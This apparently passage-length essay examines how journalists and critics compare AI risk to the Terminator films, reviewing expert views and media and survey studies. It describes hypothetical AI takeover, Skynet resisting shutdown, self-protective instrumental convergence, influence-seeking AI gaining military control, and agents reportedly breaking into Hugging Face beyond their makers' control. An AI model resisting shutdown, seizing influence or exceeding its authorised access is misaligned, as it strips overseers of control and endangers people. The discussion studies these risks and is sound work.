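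Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, said that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen" because progress still came in very specific skills within controlled domains.

Much of this is out of date. The BBC article gave playing board games and recognising faces as examples of what AI could do, and said that AI agents struggled to excel at more than one task. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, and companies run such models as agents that work for hours. The humanoid robots that Figure sent into molten steel controlled their bodies well enough to copy stunt performers, though this doesn't settle the comparison with a mouse.

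Grefenstette could still be right that nobody will build an all-powerful machine, but he would need a different reason. He described the feared scenario as one in which machines act "beyond the control and specification" of their makers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted this way to a modest degree, though they were not superintelligent.

Bengio has changed his mind about the danger. In 2019 he said people should worry more about how humans abuse AI. In 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he has since become one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of it. He may still have been right about the films, since someone can believe that AI might kill everybody without believing it would happen the way it does with Skynet.

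Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at Caltech, takes a similar view of the films. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, Curtin quotes Yue as calling many of the details "completely ludicrous" and expecting any real harm to happen in a way that looks nothing like the movies. Curtin argues that the film makes it much harder for experts to give a grounded account of AI. But Curtin also cites a survey by the consultancy Public First, which found Americans curious, interested, worried and amazed, and divided between optimists and pessimists. These mixed responses suggest that the film hasn't left the public too frightened to listen to experts.

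### Seriousness

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, told Fortson of The Times of London that he only gives interviews to journalists who first agree not to put a Terminator on the article.

Russell isn't trying to calm anyone down. He told Fortson that people are planning to make entities far more powerful than themselves, and his book *Human Compatible* describes what might go wrong. In one example, people ask a machine to cure cancer, and within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. In another, a machine corrects the acidity of the oceans with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

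Neither machine hates anybody or needs to be conscious, so a story about them doesn't need a menacing Terminator picture. Russell says nobody has any idea how to build a conscious machine, and that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build one, he would give it back.

Fortson found the rule "a tad ironic". In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen. Russell evidently doesn't object to frightening people with fiction. He can answer that his drones, unlike the Terminator, are possible today. He says the Swiss defence department built one after seeing the film, to find out whether it could. His rule has had limited success, and a review of his book in Fortson's own newspaper came with a picture of a Terminator.

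Other critics worry openly about ridicule. The pseudonymous writer skluug quotes several of them in a 2022 essay defending the comparison. On a 2021 podcast, the host played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat was real. Piper replied that stories about robots that deeply loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone who thinks of them will find the subject ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, said in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article.

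Grefenstette thought the films made people take an unrealistic danger too seriously, while Piper thought they kept people from taking a real one seriously enough. Both effects are possible in different readers, but a critic who blames the films for public opinion has to say whether they make people take the dangers of AI more or less seriously.

### Present harms and the people who build AI

Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, told the BBC that AI was already helping people to destroy democracies and corrupt economies and the rule of law. The article's own examples were facial recognition used to track and oppress Uighurs in China, bots that manipulate elections, and deepfake videos. Her complaint has held up better than Grefenstette's because it doesn't depend on AI's limitations.

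Bryson also wanted readers to see who was responsible. She said journalists should show the cubicles of the people developing AI at companies like Google and Facebook, and stop treating it as something dug out of the ground or found on Mars. Seven years later, Ann Dooms said much the same about coverage of OpenAI's blunders. Bryson skips over Terminator pictures as if they were adverts, while Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, assumes they are clickbait. The BBC reporter agreed Bryson had a point, then asked whether readers would have clicked on the story without its killer robot photo.

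In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, explains why such pictures persist. Stock photo libraries offer little except blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code, and writers rarely choose the pictures for their articles. The pictures have barely changed in 25 years, although the technology has. Mustaklem compares putting a robot on a story about a language model to illustrating an article about apples with a pear. She suspects that data labellers in Kenya, who prepare the examples AI systems learn from, would draw the technology differently.

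Replacing the pictures can be hard. Mustaklem recommends Better Images of AI, an organisation that commissions artists and lets anyone use their work, but none of its pictures suited a healthcare client of hers. Generating new ones may not help either. When the interviewer asked ChatGPT to illustrate recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots. Mustaklem advises journalists on deadline to work out what kind of AI the story is about, then look for a picture from the field where people use it.

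Her explanation is a reasonable excuse for robot pictures, since an editor may find nothing else in the photo library. It doesn't excuse catchphrase puns like "Hasta la vista", because headline writers can choose other words.

The films also probably don't always distract from present problems. Bryson told the BBC that it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons, and Lawrence said the new film might make them think about future wars.

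### The case for the comparison

skluug's essay has the title "AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not". Its author admits to having no relevant expertise, but makes the fullest case for the comparison. The argument has two premises: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. These premises make Skynet a plausible villain, and they are also why some researchers fear a real catastrophe. So when someone asks whether the threat in *The Terminator* is real, skluug thinks the honest answer is yes, apart from the time travel.

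Critics reply that real AI wouldn't hate people. skluug answers that Skynet doesn't hate them in the scripts either. In the first film it sees people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when they try to shut it down. Researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence, meaning that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and remove obstacles. skluug suspects the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague.

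That addresses hatred, but not the self-awareness that makes Skynet's operators panic. skluug quotes the lines about self-awareness from *Terminator 2* without discussing them. Russell's cancer machine is harder to compare to Skynet because it harms people while doing what they asked. It isn't defending itself and doesn't regard them as a threat.

Even so, the cancer machine satisfies both of skluug's premises, since it is more powerful than people and its goal leaves out most of what they care about. The premises summarize the worry well, but they also cover many machines that behave nothing like Skynet. Saying that AI risk is "like Terminator" therefore accurately conveys why people worry, but misleads them about what to look out for.

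skluug accepts some other differences. The war in the films is a fairly even fight, whereas a superintelligent machine would presumably win easily, but this would make the real danger "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it. Some researchers also expect a different kind of disaster. Dylan Matthews, writing for Vox, argued that an AI catastrophe would be creepier than the films, and cited scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took this to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that he also meant controlling the military, which brings the scenario closer to Skynet. A comment under the essay, apparently from Matthews, concedes the point and admits to not having seen *The Terminator* in a while.

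skluug believes that most people who reject the comparison are really afraid of sounding crazy. They risk confusing their audience if they deny the likeness and then describe machines that exterminate humanity. The essay also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support for work on asteroids. But Ord also mentions that people had just seen a comet hit Jupiter, and he isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

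Even skluug doesn't defend the catchphrases. In the essay, skluug accepts that advocates can disown the superficial things that make the films silly, such as Schwarzenegger's one-liners. The argument can therefore be used to defend comparing a real system to Skynet, but not to defend writing "Hasta la vista, humanity".

Jacobin's *The Terminator's Vision of AI Warfare Is Now Reality* (2024) offers a different defence, based on weapons that armies already use in Gaza and Ukraine. Curtin quotes its passage about footage Israel released of an enemy leader's death, which one viewer compared to a scene from *The Terminator*. The footage does resemble the film's flying machines that hunt people through ruins, but it doesn't show that a computer chose the target.

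The scholars Watts and Bode, whom Curtin also quotes, call references to the films "ubiquitous" in discussion of autonomous weapons. These references don't all have to make the weapons look bad. In written statements to United Nations talks between 2014 and 2022, the United States presented such weapons as a way to protect people, carry out commanders' orders and use force with superhuman accuracy, which is much closer to the protective Terminator of the 1991 film than to Skynet.

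### What the news contains

Before ChatGPT, news about AI was not mostly gloomy, though the complaints about it might suggest otherwise. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites two analyses of this coverage. One was a sentiment analysis, which uses software to score text as positive or negative, and it did not support the idea that AI news is negative. The other looked at the New York Times and associated content and found more optimism than pessimism over time.

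References to fictional machines were not especially common either. For *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) drew a random tenth of the AI stories from three American newspapers and CNN between 2007 and 2017, 64 items in all. Nine mentioned a fictional AI, and the Terminator films came up four times, typically in articles about autonomous weapons. Stories more often presented AI as social progress than as a Pandora's box, a technology that runs out of control. The Pandora's box frame appeared in 21 items. A second coder classified a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed on where that frame appeared, but Obozintsev warns that much of this agreement may have been due to chance.

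The Terminator was far more common in the LessWrong count of stories about the Cambridge centre than in Obozintsev's sample. The Cambridge stories were all about human extinction, while Obozintsev's sample included articles about chatbots and voice assistants, to which the Terminator is less relevant.

The tone of news coverage of AI became darker after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after. They used software to label the situation each sentence about AI describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other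 labels.

Two people then read 400 sentences that the software had linked to danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%. These percentages describe only sentences about danger, not AI news as a whole. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled.

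This study can't show whether the Terminator had anything to do with the change. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that explicitly mention AI, and their data left out pictures. They would have missed any photograph of Schwarzenegger, as well as Metro's "Hasta la vista, humanity", which mentions robots and Terminators but not AI.

A study by Roe and Perkins is more relevant to the puns because it covers headlines. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Roe and Perkins analysed 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023 to identify broad topics and narratives. This approach can identify a theme such as danger, but that theme may include both sober warnings and jokes about killer robots.

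### What the references do to readers

Counting what editors print doesn't show how readers respond to it. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested the common claim that campaigners frighten the public by calling autonomous weapons "killer robots". In a survey of 1,000 Americans, half answered questions about robots, including "killer robots", and half answered questions about weapons in drier language. Carpenter reported at Duck of Minerva, a politics blog, that most people opposed the weapons either way and the wording made almost no difference.

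A reader commented that the label might instead make the subject seem trivial. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little sign of either.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then asked another 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, and the rest answered it afterwards. They reported on the political science site Good Authority that neither the reminder of the films nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first.

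Young and Carpenter conclude that people fear the weapons themselves, not the campaigners' language. Their evidence on the language is good, but their evidence on the films is weaker because they didn't decide who watched what. People who already distrust machines may simply enjoy such films more. Most people also know these stories already. Kelley and colleagues mention a 2016 poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator*. An experiment can measure how another reminder of the films affects such people, but not what they would think if Cameron had never made *The Terminator*.

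In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of pictures of AI. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, followed by a sentence about its benefits, a sentence about its dangers, both or neither. The sentence about dangers said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Participants also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or menacing film machines, or no picture. The menacing machines were a Terminator, shown with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film.

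The pictures had a significant effect only in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines with the sentence about dangers. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw voice assistants with the sentence about benefits. The overall effect of combining text and pictures was small, and it came from a single brief exposure. Still, it suggests that a Terminator picture matters more above an alarming story than above a neutral one, so the robot pictures that critics object to on routine technology news may be less harmful than those on alarming stories.

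The same survey, reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 35 of the 1,936 participants named the Terminator or Skynet, while 554 mentioned robots. The researchers questioned 1,205 of the participants again about six months later. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in their support for AI.

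Explaining AI may change how people think about it more than removing the pictures would. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes an experiment with different definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions helped participants understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on the idea that it is sentient.

The films come up more in interviews than in surveys. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them before ChatGPT and half after. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*, and 50 of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted at some point. This is consistent with the American survey, because people are more likely to think of a film villain when asked about a very bad future than when asked about AI in general.

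Few of the students expected the films to come true. Two called science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. The students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, a complaint Piper also makes. Their interviews make this plausible, but they didn't test it.

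None of these experiments used "I'll be back" or "Hasta la vista, baby". A direct test would give people the same story under a plain headline, a headline that names Skynet and a headline with a catchphrase pun, then ask how likely and how serious they think the danger is. The existing results suggest that any difference would be small, although none of the experiments measured the effect of seeing the same joke for years. One of the Budapest students, who doesn't watch science fiction, had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from "funny jokes" on the internet.
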